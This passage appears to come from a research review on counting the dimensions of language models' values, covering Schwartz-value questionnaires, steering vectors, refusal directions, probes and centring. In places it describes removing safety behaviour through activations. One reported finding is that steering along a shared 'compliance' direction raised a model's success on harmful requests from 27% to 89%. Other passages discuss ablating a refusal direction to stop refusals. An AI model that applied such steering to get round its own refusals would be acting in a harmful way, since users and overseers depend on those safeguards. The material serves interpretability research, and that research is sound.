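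The human-like part of the structure may have come from the instructions. Of the 693 respondents, 627 had been told to desire one of Schwartz's values, such as obeying all rules or having an exciting life. Models that played these roles competently would make risk-taking and rule-following appear to be opposites, even if the models showed no such conflict without the instructions.

The number five is also partly a choice. Analysts often plot the eigenvalues in order and look for where the curve flattens. Here it flattened at the fifth or sixth component, and the researchers kept five because those factors had reliable scores.

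A confirmatory factor analysis gave the five factors limited support. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is a common minimum, they scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four groups and 0.23 for his ten values. On the root mean square error of approximation, where lower is better, they did slightly worse than both (0.12, compared with 0.10 and 0.11). None of the three fits well, and the five factors had an advantage because the researchers tested all three on values they had selected to give those factors a clear pattern.

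The five factors predicted safety somewhat better. Given a pair of models, they predicted which would score higher on a safety test 87% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the four groups and 74% for the ten values. Accuracy varied a lot between trials, with standard deviations of 9 to 16 points.

Ye and colleagues reasonably criticise the earlier study for missing achievement, self-direction and hedonism, and for relying on sampling settings, which do little to change a model's values. They also object that the words models listed together don't reproduce the order of Schwartz's circle. This objection is weaker because it assumes that models' values should follow the human order, which the earlier study set out to test.

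### People and models ranking the same statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had people and models each sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight at each end and 28 in the middle, so moving one statement up meant moving another down.

The researchers used Q methodology, which correlates respondents instead of questions. A factor in this kind of analysis is a viewpoint that several people share. The 35 human participants, who lived in 22 countries, formed three:

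- Empathic Protection, shared by 22 people
- Civic Decency, shared by eight
- Liberty and Accountability, shared by five

Leaving out any one participant barely changed these viewpoints. But three viewpoints aren't comparable with nineteen values, because the viewpoints represent types of people rather than things people care about, and a single viewpoint can include a position on every value.

The statements also cover Schwartz's values unevenly. Forty-two concern the welfare of all people, while none primarily concerns stimulation, humility or control of resources. People could differ greatly on those three values without affecting the result.

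Twelve models from four families (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures. For each model and temperature, Zheng and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the ten rankings and used the first three components to map the statements. They then compared this map with a human map based on the three viewpoints, after rotating one to fit the other. They chose three components to match the three human viewpoints, so the study doesn't show how many dimensions the models' values have.

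Agreement between the maps was 0.16 to 0.37 for GPT models, 0.12 to 0.37 for DeepSeek and 0.04 to 0.12 for Gemini, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the method picks the rotation that fits best, even two unrelated maps of this size would score about 0.1, so the Gemini results are no better than chance. Newer models didn't consistently score higher, as GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above GPT-5.2.

Two of the three Qwen models gave the same ranking every time at both temperatures, so there was no variation to map. The third scored 0.14 and 0.24. One Gemini model also had no map at temperature 0.

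The human map shows how different people disagree, while a model's map shows how its own rankings vary when it repeats the task. A model with firm priorities would give the same or nearly the same ranking each time, even if its priorities matched a human viewpoint exactly. Low agreement between the maps therefore doesn't show that a model's values are structured differently from human values.

A simpler comparison avoids this problem. For each model and temperature, the researchers correlated the average ranking with the closest human viewpoint. The median correlation was only 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that models and humans agreed almost perfectly when choosing actions for people who asked for advice.

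The ranking task may explain some of the difference, since a model had to put all 140 statements in order in one reply. Qwen3 8B, a small model, produced an identical order ten times at the higher temperature, which would be surprising if it had weighed every statement. It may have used a simpler rule, such as following the order in which the statements appeared. Rewording the prompt also changed GPT-5.1's average ranking considerably, with correlations of only 0.10 and 0.30 between the versions.

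### A representation with many dimensions

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* that any short list of dimensions will miss much of what models value. They consider even Schwartz's nineteen values too few and developed an embedding called UniVaR to capture more.

The researchers collected 87 values from five sources, including Schwartz's and Rokeach's surveys, and used language models to generate 4,296 questions about them. After paraphrasing the questions and translating them into 25 languages, they collected about a million question-and-answer pairs from 15 models. They treated each of the 127 combinations of model and language as a separate respondent. They translated everything back into English so that the language of an answer wouldn't reveal where it came from. They then trained UniVaR on eight of the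 models to give similar embeddings to answers from the same respondent and different embeddings to answers from different ones.

The test of UniVaR was whether its embeddings could identify which of the 127 respondents had produced an answer. The best version was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% for random guessing and no more than 4.0% for ordinary embeddings. On questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code, its accuracy fell to about 2.6%.

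This shows that answers to questions about values contain a lot of information about their source, but some of that information may not be about values. UniVaR's training rewarded anything that distinguishes one respondent from another, which could include a habit of hedging or a favourite kind of argument. The test on unrelated questions only partly rules this out, because UniVaR was trained only on questions about values, and its accuracy would probably have fallen on other subjects even if it had learned to recognise style.

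The test also doesn't require many dimensions, because 127 well-separated points can fit on a plane. When Cahyawijaya and colleagues projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, answers in the same language clustered together even when they came from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were close to one another, as were German, French and Spanish. "High-dimensional" refers to the length of the list of numbers that UniVaR produces. Its designers chose that length before training, so, like the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, it doesn't measure how many dimensions the values have.

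### Why the counts disagree

These studies disagree on how many dimensions models' values have, and two of them don't measure the number at all.

| Study | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | One large component and several smaller ones |
| Biedma and colleagues | 525 combinations of model and sampling settings | Three dimensions; four in base models |
| Ye and colleagues | 693 combinations of model and instruction | Five factors |
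| Zheng and colleagues | 35 people; 12 models with 20 rankings each | Three human viewpoints; no count for models |
| Cahyawijaya and colleagues | 127 combinations of model and language | Many dimensions by design; no count |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers obtained their respondents. An answer from any of these respondents has roughly three parts:

answer = the model's usual answer + the effect of its instructions or language + random variation

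A study can find dimensions only in the parts of models' answers that vary. Plisiecki and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, so their large component mainly reflects differences between models' usual answers. Biedma and colleagues added respondents by changing the sampling settings, which mostly affects the random part of the answers. Ye and colleagues added much variation through instructions about Schwartz's values. Zheng and colleagues' maps of each model contain only the random part.

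The questions also differed. A component for claiming inner experience can't emerge from lists of value words, and a dimension for excitement is unlikely to emerge from statements that barely mention it. Models could therefore have a structure of their own even if none of these counts is right.

Researchers could separate the first two parts by testing every model with every instruction, then counting the dimensions of each part. Ye and colleagues have suitable data because they gave all 21 instructions to all 33 models. Averaging each model's scores over the instructions would show how the models differ, and averaging each instruction's scores over the models would show the effect of the instructions. If the circular pattern appeared only in the instruction averages, it would come from the assigned values rather than from differences between the models.

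## Does the way a value is elicited decide the count?

A model might weigh many considerations, and its values might still appear to occupy only one or two dimensions because the researchers' prompts never made the other considerations relevant. If so, eliciting the same model's values in other ways should raise the number of dimensions found.

### Dimensions that never vary

A lender who can only say yes or no sorts applicants into two groups, whose averages can differ along only one direction. If the lender could also offer a smaller loan or ask for a guarantor, there would be four groups, whose averages could differ along up to three directions. Studies that record only whether a model refuses are likewise limited to one direction, however many factors affect its refusals.

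A direction found from a narrow sample can miss a criterion entirely and still seem to give complete control. Suppose every applicant in the sample has average savings. Subtracting the average refused applicant from the average approved one gives the direction (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), and ablating it stops every approval in that sample. Among ordinary applicants, though, the 2.3% with a savings rating above 2 would still get a loan, compared with about 19% who would get one before the ablation.

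A set of harmful requests can be too narrow in the same way. If none of the harmful or harmless requests leave out necessary information, the difference in means can't include a response to missing information. This may partly explain why ablating a safety direction left in place many of the refusals that had other causes.

With a questionnaire, the variation has to come from differences between respondents. In the simple model of Schwartz's circle, ratings vary along a (openness over conservation) and b (self-transcendence over self-enhancement). If a and b vary equally, the participation ratio of the ratings is 2. If the variance of b is a tenth of the variance of a, the ratio falls to 1.1² / 1.01, or about 1.2, although every value keeps its place on the circle. Assistants with similar training could easily vary this much more along one axis than the other.

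### Spontaneous and prompted values

Han and colleagues compared two ways of eliciting the same values. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's ten basic values. Three models answered the messages with no system prompt, and again with a system prompt telling them to prioritise one of the values. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each answer by whether it expressed the value, and its labels matched those of human annotators 91.5% of the time. The difference in means between answers that did and didn't express a value gave its direction, computed separately for spontaneous and prompted answers.

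The two directions for a value had positive cosine similarities, and adding either one usually made the model express that value more strongly. To see what each contributed on its own, the researchers removed the part of each direction that lay along the other and steered with the remainder. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5 7B's scores, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Schwartz questionnaire (6-point scale) | Answers in the model's own words (10-point scale) |
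|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Spontaneous, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap between the two directions, the prompted one kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire and the spontaneous one kept 27%. Han and colleagues infer that prompted directions contain more information of their own. But when the model answered in its own words, each direction kept about half of its effect, so the difference depends on the answer format.

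Steering with spontaneous directions also produced more varied answers than steering with prompted ones, which made the model favour words that name the value, such as "success" for achievement. Prompts that described a value without naming it reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

### What an instruction adds

Prompting also adds a component shared across values. Han and colleagues subtracted each value's spontaneous direction from its prompted one, and the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Steering models along the average difference made them more willing to obey system prompts that encouraged harmful answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 27% to 89%.

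The researchers interpret this shared part as compliance with instructions. It made models slightly better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but it cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple instructions about length, format and keywords from 30% to 15%. It may therefore have more to do with accepting an assigned role than with following instructions in general.

The shared part also makes unrelated values look more alike. The prompted direction for power had a cosine similarity of 0.23 with the persona vector for altruism, although altruism conflicts with the pursuit of power in Schwartz's theory. The spontaneous direction for power had a similarity of only 0.03. The extra similarity probably arises because researchers built both the prompted direction and the persona vector from answers to instructions.

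An addition like this can lower the span count. Suppose ten spontaneous directions are perpendicular and equally long, so their effective rank is 10. Suppose also that prompting adds the same vector to each one, and that this vector has the same length as the ten directions and is perpendicular to all of them. Any two of the prompted directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the effective rank falls to 3.1. Real directions aren't this tidy, but researchers who elicit values only through instructions may count too few dimensions unless they remove the common component.

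### The circle in the shared part

Han and colleagues found that the ten values form a rough circle when each is represented by its shared axis, the single direction that best fits the value's spontaneous and prompted vectors together. In Qwen2.5 7B, two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variation among these axes, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions. The axes of difference, which capture the contrast between the two vectors, didn't form a circle, and their first two components accounted for noticeably less of the variation. The relationships between values therefore seem to come from what the two kinds of elicitation have in common.

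The evidence that the values follow the order of Schwartz's circle is weak, and less clear than the evidence that they occupy few dimensions. The researchers rotated each model's map to fit the circle and scored the agreement, where 1 is a perfect match. In Qwen2.5 7B, the ten values scored 0.29, compared with 0.23 for random directions and 0.17 for the same axes with shuffled labels. In the other two models, they scored 0.24 and 0.25, almost exactly the same as random directions. The four broad groups of values matched better, at 0.60 to 0.71, but random directions also scored higher there, at 0.53 to 0.56.

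### Does one conversation resemble one person?

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers within one conversation fit together as one person's would. Six models answered all 57 questions of Schwartz's revised questionnaire in a single conversation, 300 times with each of five prompts, at two temperatures. The researchers correlated the nineteen values across conversations, mapped them in two dimensions, and compared the map with the human one from Schwartz and Cieciuch's study.

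| Information added to the prompt | Misfit to the human map, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| A short character sketch written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| One value to hold | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Identical maps have a misfit of 0, while two unrelated maps of nineteen values would have a misfit of about 0.92 after the usual rescaling. GPT-4 also scored about 0.92 when the prompt added nothing. With this prompt, the models' answers hardly varied from one conversation to the next. At temperature 0, Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score every time, which left no correlations to calculate. The answers varied too little to reveal the human structure, so researchers who used only this prompt might have concluded that the models lacked it.

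The prompt that worked best named one value by having the model answer as a person who, for example, obeys all rules and laws. Scores for the other eighteen values changed too, although the prompt didn't mention them. Values close to the named one on the circle scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance, following a wave-shaped curve in five of the six models.

A wave like this is enough to produce the circle. Suppose naming value j changes the score for value k by

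cos(θⱼ − θₖ) = cos θⱼ cos θₖ + sin θⱼ sin θₖ

This is the simple model of a person's ratings, with a = cos θⱼ and b = sin θⱼ. Each prompt creates a respondent with particular priorities, and prompts spread evenly around the circle create a population in which a and b vary equally. The researchers' choice of prompts therefore determines how the respondents vary, while the language model determines the angles between the values. If the prompts had named only power, achievement, benevolence and universalism, the respondents would have differed mainly along one axis, and the same language model's values would have appeared to occupy about one dimension.

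Some models produced the circle without a value in the prompt. At the higher temperature, Gemma 2 27B matched people slightly better when given an age, gender, occupation and hobby (0.15) than when given a value (0.17). Gemma 2 9B did almost as well with only a name (0.12) as with a value (0.11). These models apparently associate different kinds of people with different priorities. This is good evidence that they have learned how human values are related, but little evidence of what their own values are.

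### Simulated populations

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended this approach to seven models. They described one of the ten basic values in each prompt and combined the answers into simulated populations. Similarity to the human map ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, compared with about 0.17 for unrelated maps of ten values. Average similarity varied only between 0.79 and 0.83 when the proportions of the prompts changed. In the best mix, 53% of the simulated respondents received no value prompt, to represent people without a single dominant value.

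The induced values also affected answers about charity, helping others, personality and everyday behaviour. Their correlations with these answers resembled those found in humans, with an average agreement of 0.59. Agreement fell to about 0.42 when the researchers replaced the value descriptions with questionnaires that models prompted with the same values had filled in.

Models given detailed descriptions of people can still produce answers with fewer dimensions than those people's own answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, two models played 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey. Each prompt gave 31 facts about a participant, including 21 answers about personal values, and the model answered one of 15 other survey questions as that person. The participation ratio of the 15 answers was 9.7 for the people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

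The models' answers depended heavily on the facts closest in meaning to the question. For example, how much someone cared about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also cites earlier findings that simulated respondents answer too consistently.

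Part of the gap could come from what the prompts leave out. The 31 facts predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers but about 70% of the variation in the models'. The unpredicted part of people's answers includes the effects of personal history, passing moods and mistakes. Anything that affects only one question raises the participation ratio. If these single-question effects made up a little under half of the variation in each human answer, they would raise a ratio of 5.0 or 5.3 to 9.7 without changing how the underlying attitudes are connected.

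Describing a person to a model doesn't always make its answers more accurate either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) found no clear overall benefit when two open models answered World Values Survey questions as particular Americans. Results for most questions barely changed, while those for a few changed a lot.

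### The order and wording of questions

When a model answers a questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the prompt and can change later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 open models by fixing the answer to one yes-or-no question and recording the change in the next. In one pair, the first question was whether chess is a sport and the second was whether it is mainly a hobby. In every model, ablating a single direction left at most 17% of the effect, while ablating a random direction left most of it.

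A questionnaire's answers could therefore be correlated partly because they all pass through this direction. But the direction doesn't always pull the model towards the same answer, and in one model a different system prompt reversed how the model used it. This source of correlation could have affected the study by Rozen and colleagues, although giving the Llama models one question at a time made no significant difference. It can't explain the low participation ratios of the simulated European respondents, because each question went to the model in a separate conversation.

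Question order also affects the answers. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), about 1,140 simulated Koreans answered 36 questions several times. Up to 14% of them changed their answer to a question between runs when the order stayed the same, and up to 32% did when the order was random.

Reversing the answer options can also have a large effect. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which used a small model with 3.5 billion parameters, it moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every respondent's answers move by the same amount, the correlations and the number of factors stay the same. But suppose researchers reverse the options for only half of the respondents, which moves all of those respondents' answers by 0.20, and the answers otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.2. Two unrelated questions would then correlate at 0.2,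 and the participation ratio of 20 such questions would fall from 20 to about 11. Choosing the order separately for each question would instead add noise, which can hide weak factors.

The way researchers read a model's reply can change which answer they record. Earlier work cited in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the most likely first token of a reply often doesn't match the answer the model gives in full. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes that help a model predict individual people's answers can make the overall spread of answers less realistic, so there is no single best prompt to standardise on.

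### Low counts that survive a change of elicitation

Using different prompts and methods, researchers have found that a single direction controls refusals of harmful requests. This is the best-supported low count, but the direction is much less effective at controlling refusals made for other reasons.

Other low counts are more sensitive to how the value is elicited. Rewriting bad medical advice as code changed the misalignment direction, and step-by-step reasoning removed the confusion between moral and grammatical quality. The largest component in the 45 questionnaires also depends on the prompt.

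The small number of dimensions among Schwartz's values has held up, but only in a test of ten values with two kinds of elicitation. The two-dimensional maps from value prompts are weaker evidence, because researchers chose which priorities to vary. The way values are elicited therefore explains a good part of the low counts, but probably not the low count for harmful requests.

### Varying only the contrast set

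A better test would keep the model and method the same and change only the contrast set. Joad and colleagues came close with their eleven kinds of refusal, but their prompts differed in wording and subject as well as in the reason for refusing.

Researchers could instead write requests in which five reasons vary independently: harm to others, deception, invasion of privacy, missing information, and the need for abilities the model lacks. Each reason would be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations, and 40 requests for each combination would make 1,280 in total. For any one reason, 640 requests would have it and 640 wouldn't. The other four reasons would be equally common in both groups, so their average effects would cancel out.

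The researchers would then draw contrast sets of the same size from this pool. The narrowest would compare requests that have one reason with requests that have none, while broader ones would mix two or more reasons. They would compute directions from each set using the same layer, token position and difference-in-means procedure, then ablate those directions one at a time and then together. They would test every ablation on the same new requests and count how many directions they must ablate before refusals stop falling. Repeating each draw would show how much the count varies by chance.

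If refusal has one dimension, a direction from any narrow contrast set should stop refusals of every kind, and the count should stay at one as the sets become broader. If refusal has more dimensions than the narrow sets reveal, each direction should leave refusals for other reasons mostly intact, and the count should rise.

The researchers could also use the same requests to test whether the answer format changes the count. Besides recording refusals, they could have the model rate each request's acceptability from 1 to 10 and choose the main reason against answering it. If one direction controlled every refusal but the model still chose the right reason after they ablated it, the count of one would apply only to the final decision.

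## Can the methods of measurement count dimensions?

The tools that turn activations into a count of dimensions have limits, so even a perfect set of prompts wouldn't establish how many dimensions a model's values have. Some tools can't yield more dimensions than the researcher put in. Others give different counts for the same data, depending on whether the researcher subtracts an average first.

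### At most one direction per contrast

A difference in means gives one vector per contrast set, so k contrast sets can reveal at most k dimensions. Even if a model's refusals depended on fifty separate considerations, the eleven contrasts that Joad and colleagues built could reveal at most eleven dimensions.

The count can also be below k. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week on a circle. Contrasting each day with the average of all seven gives seven directions that lie in one plane, so their effective rank is 2. Contrasting working days with the weekend gives only one direction, which doesn't reveal the circle. We can therefore learn something about the model or the contrasts from a count well below k, but a count of exactly k may only reflect how many contrasts the researcher built.

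Ablation has a related limit. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, connect it to a theorem by Belrose and colleagues. If two groups of activations have the same average, the best linear classifier, by the usual training measures, gives every activation the same answer. Ablating the difference in means makes the averages equal, because r̂ points along μ₊ − μ₋:

(μ₊ − μ₋) − [r̂ · (μ₊ − μ₋)] r̂ = 0

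One ablation therefore removes everything a linear classifier could use to tell the two groups apart, however many considerations separate them. If the classifier stops working after the ablation, that doesn't show that the concept had one dimension. The refusal experiments are more informative. The later layers of a model aren't linear and could have used other differences between harmful and harmless requests, but refusals still fell after the ablation.

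Two groups can have the same average and still differ. Suppose harmless requests all sit near 0 along some direction, while violent requests sit at +3 and fraudulent ones at −3. If the violent and fraudulent requests are equal in number, the harmful requests also average 0, so the difference in means misses this direction. A rule based on the square of each request's position would separate harmful from harmless perfectly.

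*MANCE* (2026), which presents a method for erasing concepts from activations, deals with such cases by comparing the spread of the two groups as well as their averages:

ΔΣ = Σ₊ − Σ₋

Here Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the activations in each group vary. After equalising the averages, the method removes the two directions along which the spreads differ most, then looks for any remaining nonlinear traces. Erasing the same binary concept therefore takes one direction when only the averages are considered, three when the spreads are included, and possibly more when a classifier can use any pattern.

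### What successful steering shows

Successful steering shows that a direction is enough to change a behaviour, but not that it is the only one that would work.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a weak push, the change in the scores a model gives to possible next tokens is approximately

change in scores ≈ α J v

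where v is the steering vector and the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of the activations. If the rest of the model ignores some direction v₀, so that J v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Adding any multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well.

The proof requires a direction, v₀, that has no effect on the model's output. J changes from prompt to prompt, so this must hold for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that there are a great many such directions, because Llama 3.1 8B's activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of their 4,096 dimensions. But they measured this on 200 prompts, which can't span more than 200 dimensions. A push in a direction along which activations rarely vary may also have a strong effect on the output.

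Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They built steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Then they added random perpendicular vectors and had classifiers rate the resulting text. The ratings changed by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which researchers usually treat as negligible. But in a later test with different kinds of prompts, some differences reached about 0.7.

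Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector also changed the models' next-token scores a lot. Qwen's moved 85 to 105% as far as steering had moved them, and Llama's 54 to 84%. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. But swapping a vector for a perpendicular one of the same length is a change √2 times as large as adding one. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 0.71, which is within Qwen's range. Llama's ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, are somewhat better evidence that it responds less to the added vectors.

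They also compared each difference in means with the first principal component of the same activations. In Llama, the two vectors for sentiment had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the classifier's ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that very different vectors work equally well, or that neither had much effect on the ratings, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and it could as easily have pushed the text towards the wrong sentiment.

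The general conclusion still has good support from other work, including the concept cones for refusal and the vectors trained directly on behaviour. It matters for counting because two vectors can work through one mechanism and look almost unrelated. Let v be a direction of length 1 that controls a behaviour, and let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 3 that the model ignores. The vectors

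v + a and v + b

steer exactly as well as v, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1 and their effective rank is 1.98. A researcher could easily mistake them for two ways of controlling the behaviour. Ablation would help to expose the mistake. If the activations have no component along a to begin with, ablating v + a removes only 10% of the model's position along v, so the behaviour should hardly change.

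### Controls for probes

Researchers also look for values by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations may represent the property, or the probe may have learned the task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels and comparing the two:

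selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that learns random labels nearly as well as real ones shows little about the model. Barez and colleagues explain that such low selectivity leaves open whether the probe found the intended property or used an accidental pattern. Hewitt and Liang found that when probes were trained to label words by part of speech, simple ones were more selective than larger neural networks of similar accuracy.

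This check matters for values because researchers often have few examples. Reblitz-Richardson's moral classifiers, for instance, were trained on far fewer texts than the activations have coordinates. With so few texts, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels, so only its accuracy on new texts is informative.

However, random labels aren't always a fair control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gave each distinct word a random part of speech and tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe got 74.48% of these labels right, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. This is probably because activations contain the word's identity, so a probe can look up a word's random label just as it looks up a real one.

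A better control keeps the irrelevant pattern and breaks only the link under study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer a question directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control. Their average advantage was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

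For values, the irrelevant pattern is often subject matter. A suitable control would shuffle the value labels among texts on the same subject, such as arguments about policing. If a probe for security did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it would be detecting the subject of policing rather than the value the arguments express.

Even a highly selective probe doesn't count dimensions. Each linear probe with a yes-or-no label gives one direction, so ten labels give at most ten distinct directions, as with differences in means.

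### Features that need two dimensions

Some concepts can't be represented in one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, might split into two independent features, and a set of dog breeds would split into several features that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows down the other, and both are usually needed to locate the point.

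To find such features, they grouped similar entries in sparse autoencoder dictionaries. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many entries, each covering a short stretch, because its training penalises using several entries at once. Counting the entries would therefore overstate the number of dimensions, while using a single difference in means would understate it. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the days of the week ranked 9th on a combined measure of irreducibility, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

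Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They asked 49 questions, such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Changing only the model's position on the circle in early layers, with the other activations set to their average, shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the entire layer. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 questions correctly, so the presence of a circle is weak evidence that a model uses it.

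Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned what the space between the days represents. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved activations along it. In an early layer, this hardly changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly in between. They also tested whether the gaps between days represent time of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Stating a clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving activations along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving them in a direction outside it changed the prediction by one to two hours.

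The plane is still two-dimensional, but the days behave like seven separate states rather than points on a continuous scale. This matters for Schwartz's circle because the theory says neighbouring values blend into each other. A model could instead arrange ten values in a ring with nothing between conformity and security. Researchers could check by moving activations from one value to the next and recording whether the model's choices change gradually.

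Few of the high-scoring groups that Engels and colleagues found had a clear interpretation. The researchers don't know whether multi-dimensional features are rare or whether their method misses them, so the absence of other known examples is weak evidence about values.

### One data set, two counts

The circles that Engels and colleagues found usually showed up in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the whole group of features was active. Schwartz likewise recommends plotting the second and third factors in a factor analysis of people's value ratings, because the first reflects how people use the rating scale.

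A simple example shows how much this common component matters. Suppose each of ten value directions is

v = g + c

where g is the same for every value and has a squared length of 9, and c is one of ten evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, perpendicular to g. Each direction has a squared length of 10, of which g contributes 9. Subtracting the average of the ten directions removes g and leaves the circle.

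| | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length in the largest dimension | 90% | 50% |
| Share in the two largest dimensions | 95% | 100% |
| Effective rank | 1.2 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity of opposite values | 0.8 | −1 |

The same ten directions support a count of one dimension before subtraction and two after it. Even opposite values look alike at first, and subtraction then removes all evidence that the values had anything in common. The geometry alone can't show which count is more useful, because that depends on what g represents.

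Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, give a real example of a very large common component. They looked for 21 organisational values, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation, in three models with 3.8 to 7 billion parameters. Each workplace scenario involved several of these values. They computed differences in means for two kinds of contrast. The first was between answers that followed all the relevant values and answers that violated them all. The second was between answers to a prompt that listed all the relevant values and answers to a prompt that left one out. For the second kind, they kept a pair only if the answer to the prompt with the missing value failed to comply with that value and both answers still complied with at least half of the others.

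| Model | Contrast | Average cosine similarity, ignoring sign | Effective rank, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | All values together | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| | One value left out | 0.09 | 16.53 |
| Mistral 7B | All values together | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| | One value left out | 0.10 | 16.06 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | All values together | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| | One value left out | 0.45 | 3.57 |

In Qwen, the count rose from about 1 to more than 16 without any change to the model, the layer or the list of values. This is the clearest evidence that a low span count can result from how researchers build their contrasts. An average similarity of 0.94 means that the common component holds about 94% of the squared length of the 21 directions, close to the 90% in the worked example. The low rank is almost no evidence of how many dimensions the other 6% occupies, which could be anywhere from one to twenty.

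The common component may still be real. Only the first kind of contrast includes answers that deliberately violate values, so it may pick up a general distinction between complying with values and violating them, which the second kind leaves out. But although this component dominates the geometry, it had little effect on behaviour. Steering with one vector built from all the directions changed the share of scenarios in which a model followed every relevant value by no more than about two percentage points.

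The higher figures aren't reliable counts either. Qwen's 21 directions came from only 384 pairs of answers, or about 18 per value, so noise probably raises the figure. The values also didn't respond independently to steering. In a further test, the average change in the intended value was smaller than the average size of the changes in the others. In Qwen and Mistral, compliance with the intended value fell. An effective rank of 16 therefore doesn't mean a researcher can control 16 values separately.

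### Raw and centred ratings in people

Psychologists have argued for years about the same subtraction. Many value researchers centre their data by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Schwartz argues for this because people use rating scales differently, and because behaviour depends on which values they put ahead of others. Someone who rates everything 5 or 6 may have the same priorities as someone who rates everything 2 or 3.

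Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centred ratings in six samples, from 69 British students to 54,673 residents of 29 European countries. The first principal component of the ten raw value scores accounted for 27 to 46% of the variation. It correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.978 and 0.995, so centring amounts to removing this component.

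Ordinary multidimensional scaling produced Schwartz's circle from both raw and centred ratings, although centred ratings fitted a perfect circle better. The number of dimensions changed in unfolding, a method that places people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. Centred ratings had needed two dimensions in earlier work. Raw ratings needed three, but at least 94% of the variation in the ten values' positions still lay in one plane. The third dimension mostly reflected people's average ratings, with people who had lower averages further from the plane.

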